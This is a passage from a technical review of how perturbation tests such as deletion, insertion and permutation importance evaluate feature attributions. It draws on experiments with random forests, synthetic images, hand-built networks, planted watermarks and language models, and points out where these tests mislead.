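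The training observations lie along the diagonal, where both features are low or both are high. The point $(0.9, 0.1)$ is in a corner with no training data, so the leaf containing it must extend far enough to include some observations. In some trees the leaf extends upwards to observations where both features are high, and the tree outputs a value close to 0.9. In others it extends sideways to observations where both are low, and the output is close to 0.1.

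The direction depends on which feature the tree used for its splits. Each split in a forest can use only a random subset of the features, so many splits use $x_2$. This does little harm on real data, because $x_2$ is a good substitute for $x_1$.

Suppose the original input is $(0.9, 0.9)$ and shuffling changes $x_2$ to 0.1. The true value of $y$ is still 0.9. If 70 percent of the trees output 0.9 and 30 percent output 0.1 (invented proportions), the forest's output drops from 0.9 to 0.66. The test therefore measures an effect of 0.24 for $x_2$, even though $x_2$ has no effect on $y$.

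The fitted forest's output does depend on $x_2$ in that corner, but no real input lies there. Where the data lie, the output barely depends on $x_2$.

The leaves explain why a useless feature gains importance, but Hooker and Mentch acknowledge that they don't fully explain the result with ten features, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ both matter and both rise in the ranking. They suggest a second cause. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are positively correlated, their joint effect on the target is large, so the trees split on them more often and fit their effects more closely. Trees flatten the effect of a feature near the ends of its range, where each leaf averages over observations from one side only, and extra splits reduce this flattening. If so, part of the higher ranking reflects a real difference in how well the forest learned each feature, and a test with realistic replacement values might not remove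 it.

Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on the same two-feature problem and found that the networks' outputs varied much more in the empty corners of the input space than near the training data. Permutation importance counts an error in either direction as a loss of accuracy, so this instability inflates the measured importance.

### Why more data helps only partly

To study the effect of sample size, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, so that both should rank below $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. They tried correlations from 0 to 0.9 and datasets of 100 to 5,000 observations, with 20 simulations for each combination.

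In small datasets, any correlation tended to push $x_1$ and $x_2$ above the three more important features. The problem was worst with the version of permutation importance built into the forest software, which tests each tree on observations it did not train on. As the datasets grew, the error disappeared when the correlation was weak but only shrank when it was strong. With strong correlations, the average rank of the two features never fell below 5. The correct average is 4, because they tie with $x_8$ for places 3 to 5.

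The 5,000 observations were not enough because a strong correlation leaves some regions almost empty of real data, and shuffling still puts altered inputs there. For example, shuffling puts 4 percent of the altered inputs in the corner where $x_1$ is above 0.8 and $x_2$ is below 0.2, whatever the correlation. If the correlation is 0.5, a little under 1 percent of real observations also fall in this corner, so a dataset of 5,000 has about 40 of them. At 0.9, the share is roughly 1 in 270,000, and a dataset of 5,000 will almost certainly have none.

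### Artificial images with a signal and a distractor

Wilming and colleagues built a benchmark of 8 × 8 images in which a group of pixels acts as a suppressor. Each image is a weighted sum of three parts:

$$x = \lambda_1 a y + \lambda_2 d \rho + \lambda_3 \eta.$$

The class $y$ is −1 or 1, and $a$ is a fixed signal pattern with one blob in the upper left and one in the lower left. The distractor pattern $d$ has blobs in the upper left and upper right, and its strength $\rho$ is a random number unrelated to the class. The term $\eta$ is correlated noise over the whole image. The upper right corner therefore has no relation to the class, but a classifier can use it to estimate the distractor and subtract that estimate from the upper left.

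For each of five signal strengths, the team generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each. They counted a pixel as important if it contained any signal, and measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen important pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

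At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost always right. Permutation importance and LIME levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.6, while Pattern and other methods that use the covariances of the data came close to 1. Permutation importance assigned much less importance to the lower left blob, which contains signal and no distractor, than to the upper right blob, which contains no signal. In a harder version without the lower left blob, the classifier had to rely more on the upper right blob, and the methods that had assigned importance to the upper right blob did worse.

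A low AUROC can also mean that a method left out important pixels. Permutation importance highlighted only a few pixels, and a classifier may not need every pixel that contains signal. The team therefore added a measure that mostly ignores omissions. The gap between methods narrowed, but their ranking stayed similar.

As in the two-feature example, the classifiers are linear, so the figure of 0.6 provides little evidence about out-of-distribution inputs. The answer key also follows the association property. The classifier's own weights, which describe its function completely, highlighted the upper right corner too, so an accurate description of the model would lose points on this benchmark.

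### A network with weights set by hand

Hooker and Mentch judged their forests by the equation behind the data, although a forest may have learned something else. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, demonstrate this risk with a network trained on just two images, one per class. Each image has one object in the centre and another at the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when it received only the objects at the edge. With only the objects in the centre, its accuracy was 50 percent, the same as guessing. An attribution that ignored the centre would be right about this network, but wrong according to an answer key that included both objects. (The check is itself a removal test on unfamiliar images.)

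To be certain of the right answer, Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a network themselves. Its input is a picture with four patches of different colours on a dark grey background, and its task is to name the colour with the most pixels. A pixel has three values, for red, green and blue. The detector for the colour $(R, G, B)$ computes

$$C(r, g, b) = \text{ReLU}\left(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\right),$$

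where $I_R(r)$ is 1 if $r$ equals $R$ and 0 otherwise, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matches for each colour. Pixels of the winning colour therefore count in favour of the answer, pixels of the other three colours count against it, and background pixels have no effect.

The team also wanted the network to behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, as trained networks often do. They added detectors that respond to any colour other than the four patch colours and the background, and connected them at random to the counting layers. They then ran insertion, deletion and sensitivity-n with black as the replacement value. A person can hardly tell black, $(0, 0, 0)$, from the background, $(20, 20, 20)$, but black activates the extra detectors, so replacing even a background pixel can change the output.

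Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by how well they matched the right answer, and again by each of the three tests. The table gives the rank correlations they report, along with those for a comparison network.

| Test | Network disturbed by unfamiliar colours | Comparison network |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.81 |

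The paper labels the comparison network as free of the effect of unseen data and concludes that this effect makes the tests unreliable. Its appendix gives reason to doubt that comparison. The two networks differ in the weights of their counting layers, but according to the appendix, the comparison network still has the extra detectors and "remains susceptible" to unfamiliar colours.

According to the appendix, the answer keys also differ, in that the ranking for the disturbed network counts only pixels that favour the answer, while the ranking for the comparison network also counts pixels that weigh against it. The deletion test put the eight methods in the same order on both networks, so a change in the test results can't explain the rise from 0.47 to 0.61.

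The correlations don't match the ranks printed in the paper either. Recalculating them from those ranks gives −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 for the disturbed network, and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 for the comparison network. The agreement is still better in the comparison network, but with only eight methods and two answer keys, the experiment can't show how much of the disagreement comes from unfamiliar colours.

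Insertion and deletion would still disagree somewhat with the answer key even if the replacement values kept the altered inputs within the training distribution. The comparison with the answer key uses an F1 score, which depends on the sizes of the attribution scores, whereas insertion and deletion don't take those sizes into account.

Zhang and colleagues also built a network that counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30. Black is the correct replacement value for this network, and the three tests had rank correlations of 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00 with the answer key. But the team had to modify the tests, because removing 30 white pixels leaves the remainder unchanged. The modified tests check whether each single removal changes the output, which amounts to counting the white pixels among those removed. The answer key defines the relevant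 pixels in the same way, so close agreement is to be expected.

The experiment gives clearer evidence about attribution methods that need a replacement value themselves. On the colour network, Integrated Gradients and a method that covers small patches of the image both failed when they used black as their reference and passed when they used the true background colour. If the test also uses black, an attribution may score well because it shares the test's error.

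### Planting a feature in real photographs

A network with weights set by hand may behave differently from a trained one. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network in the ordinary way but changed the data so that it had to learn a particular feature. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original photographs could predict them. They then altered every photograph with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the image, so that only the alteration predicted the label.

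More generally, suppose each photograph keeps its original label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the opposite label. A model that ignores the planted feature then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1 - r)$. When $r = 1/2$, the labels are random and this limit is 50 percent. Such a model would label at least 190 of 200 test photographs correctly with a probability of about $10^{-44}$, so a network that does so must be using the planted feature.

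The team trained 100 networks, and 70 percent of them exceeded 95 percent accuracy. An attribution for one of these networks should put nearly all of its scores inside the altered region. None of the five methods did this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 percent of the attribution in regions that covered 40 percent of the image. A random map would have placed 40 percent there.

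They found a similar failure with text. They gave beer reviews random labels, changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, and trained a classifier that exceeded 97 percent accuracy. The classifier's attention weights determine how much each word contributes to its summary of the review, and some researchers treat such weights as attributions. The articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received 8.6 percent of the attention.

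Zhou and colleagues evaluated attributions on these networks without running perturbation tests, but their experimental design reveals a weakness in such tests. A network may classify a photograph as negative because it has no watermark in the corner where one could appear. A correct attribution would then highlight that corner. If a deletion test paints the corner grey, the watermark is still absent, so the output may stay the same and the correct attribution would score badly. To detect this reliance, the test would have to add a watermark. The team noticed a related problem in the attributions, which often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

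They also argue, without an experiment, that removal tests fail when either of two features is enough for the prediction, as in the $\max(x_1, x_2)$ example earlier.

A planted feature also makes a realistic test possible. Because the labels are random, the watermark is independent of everything else in the photograph, so adding or removing it produces an image that could have been in the training data. Somebody who knows about such an artefact beforehand can compare the network's output on the same photograph with and without it, without having to choose grey, black or blur as a replacement. The method doesn't help with artefacts nobody has thought of, which are the ones people most want attributions to find.

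### Pasted objects and relative importance

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, rely on knowing that a feature matters more to one network than to another, without specifying exactly how important it is. They pasted objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, in all combinations. They trained one network to recognise the object and another to recognise the scene, so the same dog should matter more to the object network.

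They checked this by removing either the object or the scene. The table shows each network's accuracy. Guessing would give 10 percent.

| Images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Objects pasted into scenes | 91.1 percent | 94.0 percent |
| Original scenes without the objects | 9.7 percent | 95.5 percent |
| Objects on a grey background | 93.1 percent | 9.8 percent |

The check is itself a perturbation test, and it works well here. The grey background is unlike any of the training images, but the object network's accuracy still rose slightly. Removing a whole object or scene also removes all the relevant evidence, so the difference between the networks is clear. Most attribution tests compare much smaller regions, where the replacement could have as large an effect as the missing information.

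In another experiment, Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks with a dog as a shortcut, adding it to every image of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. They expected the dog to become gradually less important as it became less specific. To check, they removed the dog from the bamboo forest images, which had contained one for all ten networks. For the networks with dogs in one to six classes, accuracy on bamboo forests fell by 14 to 21 percentage points, with no steady trend. For the other four, it changed by 2 points or less. The experiment therefore separates two groups of networks well but doesn't establish an order within each group.

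Zhou and colleagues object that a scene network could ignore a pasted object even if the object predicts the class perfectly, because the scene is also enough to identify the class. Removing the dog lowered accuracy by up to 21 points, which largely rules this out for the dog. Accuracy should not have fallen that much if the network had ignored it. But the conclusion that the network uses the dog depends on the removal test as well as on the design of the data.

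The photographs of bamboo forests without dogs also show that a realistic image can be outside the training distribution, since these networks were trained only on bamboo forests with dogs. The drop in accuracy is useful evidence here because it shows that the network had learned to associate bamboo forests with dogs, which is what the experimenters wanted to detect. Whether an unfamiliar input spoils a test depends on why it is unfamiliar and what the test is meant to measure.

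Yang and Kim did not check deletion or similar tests against the known right answers. They chose their approach partly to avoid evaluating attributions on inputs outside the training distribution.

### Removing whole parts from rendered birds

*FunnyBirds*, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, includes altered images in the training data. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 artificial bird species, rendered with varying backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. Each species is a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. The software can render the same scene without the beak, so there is no grey patch or beak-shaped hole.

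The training set also includes birds with missing parts. If several species share the remaining parts, the network learns to give those species equal probability. A bird without a beak is therefore within the training distribution and has a defined correct answer. One of the tests removes one part at a time, measures how far the correct species' score falls, and checks whether that drop correlates with the total attribution inside the part.

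This largely solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but the importance scores treated as correct still come from a perturbation test. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time assumes the network processes each part separately, which may not be true.

The numbers in their design show how much this assumption matters. There are 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, which makes 2,592 combinations, and the team picked 50 of them at random as the species. When a bird has lost its tail, another species can match its other four parts only if it is one of the 8 combinations that differ in the tail alone. The probability that the other 49 species include at least one of these 8 is about 15 percent. For the eyes, it is about 4 percent.

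In most cases, then, the four remaining parts still identify the species. A network that had learned the task perfectly would usually remain just as confident when any single part was removed, so removing parts one at a time would give each an importance near zero, even though the parts are the only evidence the network has. A real network may rely more on some parts, and the test can detect this, but a low score doesn't mean that a part is irrelevant. Hesse and colleagues also use tests that remove or keep several parts together, which avoid some of this difficulty.

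### How far the results carry over to ordinary models

These experiments are good evidence that perturbation tests can fail, but they don't measure how often. One clear failure refutes the claim that a test works for every model and dataset. The forest that gives importance to a useless feature is such a failure, and its cause isn't specific to the simulation. Any tree must produce an output for every combination of values, and its leaves can only average the data they contain.

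The size of the error is harder to generalize. Hooker and Mentch used little noise so that the effect would be easy to see, and their correlation of 0.9 is strong, though neighbouring pixels and related medical measurements can be at least as strongly correlated. Zhang and colleagues chose how their network would react to unfamiliar colours. A trained network might react less, or in a consistent direction that favours particular attribution methods. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and they did not test transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

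Hooker and Mentch also tried real data, with a forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it and tested the original forest, but low when they shuffled it and trained a new forest before measuring accuracy. This fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because nobody knows the right answer for these data. The original forest might depend heavily on temperature even though a new forest could replace it with the "feels-like" temperature, which is also in the rental records.

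Borgonovo and colleagues later reached the same diagnosis as Hooker and Mentch, and report that three alternatives to unrestricted shuffling reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

An attribution method's success on artificial data is weaker evidence than its failure. Yang and Kim say that a method that does well on their pasted images may still be wrong on natural ones, but that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. Wilming and colleagues do not claim that their figures hold in other fields, and recommend simulations with realistic data from the field in question.

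Zhou and colleagues propose something similar for individual projects. Before analysing the real model, developers should train one that is certain to use a known feature, and check that their attribution method finds it. A perturbation test could be checked in the same way. A developer could plant a watermark, then use the deletion test to score one map that highlights it and another that highlights a random region of the same size. Unless the correct map scores better, there is little reason to trust the test's results on the real model. If it does score better, the developer knows that the test can work for a single conspicuous feature that is independent of the rest of the image, but ranking thousands of correlated pixels is harder.

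## Experiments on trained image and language models

Researchers can keep a trained network and its heat maps fixed and change only the test, even when the correct attributions are unknown. If the ranking of attribution methods then changes, the change in the test must be the cause. Such an experiment can't show which ranking is right, but it shows how much a ranking depends on the replacement rule and other settings.

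### One network and many replacement rules

*Back to the Baseline* compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using over 2,000 photographs for the deletion test. The replacement rules included single values such as zero or the median, random noise, shuffled neighbouring pixels, and rules that keep part of the picture's frequency spectrum. The methods' ranking in the deletion test depended heavily on the rule, so someone promoting a new method could pick a rule that favours it. The ranking also depended heavily on the rule for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches.

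On the ResNet-50, the order under insertion changed much less, but the paper does not present this as a good sign. It measured the distance from each altered image to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it.

The comparison makes deletion look slightly better than it is. In a deletion test the output starts high and falls, so for almost any attribution most of the area under the curve comes from the early steps. But the ranking of methods depends on the gaps between their curves, and those gaps may appear later, when the images are less like the training images.

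Under most replacement rules, the network still confidently predicted some class even when every pixel in the image had been replaced. The paper therefore builds a separate blank image for each network by searching for one that brings the activity in the second-to-last layer close to zero. By the paper's own measures, this blank image removes more information than the usual rules do for the same departure from the training distribution. No experiment with known answers shows that it also ranks attributions better.

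### The best ranking can change even for a linear model

*Back to the Baseline* also proves that, for a linear model, any attribution that ranks features by weight times value gets the lowest deletion area when the test replaces features with zero. Integrated Gradients and RISE both rank a linear model's features this way.

The proof then covers a rule that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature. According to the proof, ranking by weight alone, as the plain gradient does, gives the lowest area. This result has the wrong sign, because noise with a positive average raises the output when the weight is positive, so altering the largest weights first gives the highest area.

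The four-feature function from earlier, $f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 + 0x_4$, shows the problem. Its output is 3.6 for the original input $(0.2, 1, 1, 1)$. The table lists the average output after zero to four changes.

| Ranking of the features | Replace with zero | Add noise |
|---|---|---|
| by weight times value: 2, 3, 1, 4 | 3.6, 1.6, 0.6, 0, 0 | 3.6, 4.6, 5.1, 6.6, 6.6 |
| by weight: 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.6, 3.0, 1.0, 0, 0 | 3.6, 5.1, 6.1, 6.6, 6.6 |
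| by weight, reversed: 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3.6, 3.6, 2.6, 0.6, 0 | 3.6, 3.6, 4.1, 5.1, 6.6 |

The paper's broader conclusion still holds, because the best ranking does change with the rule. But the ranking that scores best under noise puts feature 4 first, even though that feature is useless. A deletion test assumes that altering an important feature lowers the output, and that assumption fails under the noise rule.

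### Removing the most or the least important features first

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) created 40 versions of the test by combining five replacement rules, four ways of dividing a picture (from 25 to 5,000 regions) and two ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. They used 100 ImageNet photographs to rank half a dozen attribution methods and a random ordering.

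The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings when the test removed the most important regions first, and 23 when it removed the least important first. Some rankings differed only by a swap near the bottom, but the top places changed too. Here are the rankings of three common methods, best first. LRP is layer-wise relevance propagation.

| Replacement | Most important first | Least important first |
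|---|---|---|
| pieces of other training images | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| realistic filling by a diffusion model | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient |

To explain the pattern, Blücher and colleagues remove regions in random order and average the probability that the network still gives to the original class:

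$$\text{R-OMS} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi} \left[ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=0}^{n} f\left(x^{(k)}_{\pi}\right) \right].$$

Here $\pi$ is a random order, $n$ is the number of regions, and $x^{(k)}_{\pi}$ is the image after $k$ removals. The name stands for "reference-out-of-model-scope", but a high score is good because it means the network still recognises the original object in the altered images.

This score limits how much an attribution can gain over a random ordering. If the random curve averages 0.2, and the output stays between 0 and 1, an attribution can lower the most-important-first curve by at most 0.2 on average and raise the least-important-first curve by at most 0.8. The data fit this account. As the score rose, the curves of different methods moved further apart when the most important regions went first (a correlation of 0.88) and closer together when the least important went first (−0.92).

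Filling the removed regions with pieces of other images makes the output collapse quickly, so removing the least important regions first leaves a wider range of scores for telling methods apart. With diffusion filling, the output stays high, and removing the most important regions first gives the wider range. In the table, the two versions with the wider range both rank the methods in the order LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients. The other two versions also agree with each other, but on a different order, so a narrow range of scores may not fully explain the difference.

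Blücher and colleagues recommend subtracting the most-important-first area from the least-important-first area, which cancels the random curve. Samek and colleagues had already used this measure, the area between the two curves. It reduced the number of rankings to 7, from 17 and 23 for the separate directions, and the remaining disagreements concerned neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across the 40 versions was 0.0005, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the separate directions.

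*Back to the Baseline* tested 10 replacement rules and 12 attribution methods and found that the subtracted score still gave unstable rankings. It suggests that Blücher and colleagues tried too few rules that remove information thoroughly. That may be right, but some of the extra instability may come from comparing more methods, since 12 methods can be ordered in far more ways than 7.

### Two readings of the same fall in output

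The two studies interpret a fall in the network's scores in opposite ways. *Back to the Baseline* takes it as a sign that the rule has removed information well. Blücher and colleagues take a sharp fall in the original class's score as a sign that the network can't make proper use of what remains. Either can be true, and the output alone doesn't show which. A rule that changed nothing would get the highest possible R-OMS score, so a high score doesn't show that a rule removes features well.

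Blücher and colleagues offer some independent support for their reading. Vision transformers can process an image with some patches left out, so no replacement values are needed. Leaving patches out produced scores and internal network activity similar to those with diffusion filling. This counts against the idea that diffusion keeps the scores high only by redrawing the object, although images with missing patches may also be outside the transformer's training distribution.

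How well a replacement rule works also depends on the network. Of the study's two ResNet-50 networks, the one trained on heavily distorted images recognised objects even when average-coloured patches covered much of the picture, but the one trained in the standard way did not. Still, the replacement rule accounted for the most variation in the R-OMS score, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions.

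### Heat maps that ignore the network

When the R-OMS score was low, the random ordering beat established attribution methods in both directions. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues looked for such failures. They ran nine attribution methods and three dummy maps through 14 measures of quality, six of which tested faithfulness. The dummy maps, which use no information about the network, were random numbers, the output of a simple edge detector, and a smooth bump in the middle of the picture.

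The experiment ran a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and another ResNet-50 on 2,000 small CIFAR-10 images. No faithfulness test ranked all three dummies poorly on every network and dataset. One test ranked the central bump best on one dataset and worst on another. Pixel flipping and selectivity, a variant that removes square patches, both ranked the random map well with ResNet-50.

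Some of these results may be weaker evidence against the tests than they appear. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and an edge detector traces its outline, so a centered bump or an edge map could pick out useful pixels without using any information about the network. If an attribution method is poor enough, the bump may identify important pixels more accurately and deserve its higher score.

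The random map's result is harder to justify. A plausible explanation is that the random map spreads false values over the whole picture, so they soon reach every part of the object, while a heat map that concentrates on one important spot leaves the rest of the object intact for longer. The random map would then lower the output faster without having identified anything important.

### Searching for the highest score

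A random map can score well by luck, but researchers can also search for a high-scoring map directly. Schinagl and colleagues did this by training a network to produce rankings that score well on deletion and insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) presents a similar method, which estimates the insertion area from a few randomly chosen values of $k$, the number of top-ranked pixels kept. This works because the area is an average over all values of $k$.

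Ra-NEM trains a second network to score every pixel using the internal activity of the network being explained. In each training step, it picks several values of $k$, keeps the top $k$ pixels, replaces the others, and adjusts the second network to keep the original prediction strong. Each pixel is either kept or replaced, so small changes in the scores usually have no effect. Ra-NEM therefore uses random noise and a smooth approximation of the ranking to give training a direction in which to improve.

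Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others. Averaged over four classifiers, its insertion area minus its deletion area was 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. It came first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG-16, where it scored 0.139 lower than RISE. Møller and colleagues suspect that it falls short in such cases because it predicts a ranking from its training on other images, without running any tests on the image being explained.

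Most people use the insertion area as evidence that the heat map shows which pixels the network used for the original image. A high score such as 0.494 is weaker evidence of this if the method had access to the test during training, just as a high exam mark is weaker evidence of a student's ability if the student practised on the same questions. If faithfulness means only a large insertion area, however, searching for the largest area is the right approach.

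Tests that Ra-NEM did not train on are therefore more informative. In one, it had to replace 16.8 percent of the input with zeros to change a ResNet-50's predicted class, while RISE had to replace 24.2 percent. Ra-NEM had not trained on this measure, but replacement with zero was one of its three training rules. In another test, Møller and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights, and the heat maps changed almost completely. This shows that the maps depend on the classifier, but not that they represent it accurately.

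### An extreme case

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimise the insertion curve separately for each image. They create five masks that replace between 10 and 90 percent of the picture, with each smaller visible area inside the next larger one. They adjust every mask to raise the score of the predicted class, then average the five masks into a heat map.

The table compares these maps with existing methods on 3,000 ImageNet images per network. Grad-CAM builds its heat map from the activity in a late layer. FG-VCE had the highest insertion area of the existing methods.

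| Heat map | VGG-16 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | ResNet-50 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.480 | 0.125 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| FG-VCE | 0.487 | 0.114 | 0.566 | 0.149 |
| direct optimisation | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.849 | 0.207 |

Direct optimisation scores far better than the other methods on the insertion test, but its maps consist of scattered fragments. The same procedure also made five convolutional networks predict a requested class in 93 to 100 percent of cases when it started from a completely black image. Since a black image contains no evidence for any class, the pattern must have come from the masks themselves.

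These maps, however, have the worst deletion areas of all the methods compared, apart from one tie on a dataset of bird photographs. This is a reason to run both tests.

Combining the two results into one number removes the warning, however. If we subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, the optimised maps score 0.544 on VGG-16, where no existing method scores above 0.386, and 0.642 on ResNet-50, where none scores above 0.424. The optimised maps also beat every existing method on the bird photographs. Both tests replace pixels with zero here, so this difference corresponds to the combined score that Blücher and colleagues recommend. That score may help with disagreements between ordinary methods, but it doesn't protect against maps optimised for insertion.

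### Whether the network reaches its answer in the same way

Zhang and McMillan think the optimised maps succeed by "pathway rerouting", in which the altered image leads to the same answer through different internal features. An ordinary insertion test can't detect this because it records only the output.

They designed a check based on the network's channels, which are its internal feature detectors. Working on the original image, they switch off one channel at a time in a late layer, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the predicted class most. They stop when the probability has fallen to less than half. These channels supported the original prediction. They then repeat the insertion test with the same channels switched off, and calculate

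$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion area without these channels}}{\text{normal insertion area}}.$$

The insertion score depends on the channels that supported the original prediction when $\rho$ is low, but hardly depends on them when $\rho$ is close to 1.

Direct optimisation had a $\rho$ of 0.79 on VGG-16 and 0.82 on ResNet-50. RISE, Grad-CAM and the other methods compared on this measure had values between 0.36 and 0.46. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels barely reduced the score for any method, so the choice of channels matters.

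This is strong evidence that something is different about the optimised images, but not necessarily that they take a different route. The optimisation may simply drive the class score so high that the network can lose its most useful channels and still be confident. Some of the measurements fit this alternative. On ResNet-50, the internal activity under direct optimisation differed greatly from the original in size, with a mean squared difference of 1.49, compared with 0.82 for Integrated Gradients. But its direction stayed closer to the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.59 against 0.49. (A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction.)

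The check has the same weakness as the tests it is meant to improve, because forcing several channels to zero may put the network in a state it never reached during training. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge this and add that the measure has no threshold separating faithful maps from unfaithful ones. On a vision transformer, where they masked patches instead of channels, the measure did not single out direct optimisation, which scored 0.453, slightly below two existing methods.

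As a remedy, they repeat the optimisation but block any step that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image. The strictest version of this constraint cuts the success rate on black images to 0.1 percent for both networks and brings $\rho$ back to the range of ordinary methods. The insertion areas fall to 0.512 on VGG-16 and 0.590 on ResNet-50, which removes about nine tenths of the lead over the best existing method. Most of that lead therefore required moving internal activations away from their original values.

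The small remaining lead could mean that the restricted maps really are slightly better. It could also arise because the method still optimises for the test, while its competitors don't.

### Language models and the number of words kept

In tests on text, more often than in tests on images, two attributions may remove very different amounts of the input. Deletion and insertion curves keep the number of features equal at every step. In 2024, Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan proposed two tests for text that instead treat each word's attribution score as a probability. The sufficiency test keeps each word with that probability and otherwise sets the numbers that represent the word to zero. The comprehensiveness test removes each word with that probability. In this version, higher scores are better on both tests.

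The idea was to use the full range of scores and avoid the unnatural text left by cutting out whole sets of words. However, Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, note that an attribution with higher scores keeps more words. On film reviews with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the average number of words kept ranged from 8 to 80 across methods.

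Random scores kept 80 words, the most of any method, and ranked second of eight on sufficiency, at 0.132. Huang and Chan's own method ranked first, at 0.138, and kept 62 words. The third-ranked method scored 0.089. The random scores did well because a model behaves more normally when it receives more of the review.

To remove this advantage, Huang and Chan raise all the scores of an attribution to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

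$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_m$ are the scores of the $m$ words. Suppose one method gives three words the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The first keeps half the words on average and the second keeps 80 percent. With $\alpha = 3.28$, the second list becomes 0.71, 0.48 and 0.31, which also averages one half. The order of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5 to 95 percent and take the area under the resulting curve.

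The corrected test gave random scores the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, so the correction fixed the obvious error. The five datasets included film reviews, yes-or-no questions and open-ended writing.

It did not fix comprehensiveness, on which random scores still beat three of the eight real methods for one model and two for the other. On a set of short film-review sentences, random scores did best of all nine methods for one of the models. Even for sufficiency, the example curves for these sentences show most methods beating random scores only when the test keeps somewhat more than half the words. Huang and Chan leave open whether the models need the surrounding text or the methods rank the top words badly.

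The yes-or-no questions gave the strangest results. The comprehensiveness score divides the change in the model's output by the change from blanking the entire text. On one model, the average for these questions reached 2.4, so partial removal had a much larger effect than total removal. Losing the right words can do this, since deleting "not" from a sentence may mislead a model more than deleting the sentence. But random removal also reached 1.9, which suggests that damaged text has an effect of its own. (The ratio can also become very large when blanking everything changes little.)

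These large values distort the averages. Huang and Chan's own attribution method ranked first on that model, with an average comprehensiveness of 0.92 over the five datasets. Without the yes-or-no questions, its average would be 0.55, slightly behind two older methods at 0.57.

### An attribution for tables that never alters a row

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, compute attributions without altering inputs. They argue that a score is valid only if the data distribution supports it, and that synthetic rows break this condition. Their method measures how common a feature's value is among the rows that the classifier puts in the predicted class, and subtracts how common it is among the other rows. If most patients classified as high-risk are about 70 and few others are, an age of 70 gets a high score.

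This calculation never runs the classifier on an artificial patient, so extrapolation can't affect it. However, it could assign importance to BMI, which the mortality model does not use, and it treats each feature separately, so it misses features that matter only in combination. The attribution only describes how existing rows differ between predicted classes, so altering single columns would be a poor way to test it.

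### How strong is the case for these tests?

In defense of perturbation tests, many of these failures may come from careless settings, and some rankings are stable. Stassin and colleagues compared four replacement rules on ResNet-50: black, white and two kinds of random value. With selectivity, the rank correlation between any two rules was above 0.85, so changing the rule reversed the order of at most about five of the 66 pairs formed by their twelve maps. With pixel flipping, the correlation sometimes fell below 0.2, which means that more than 26 pairs reversed order.

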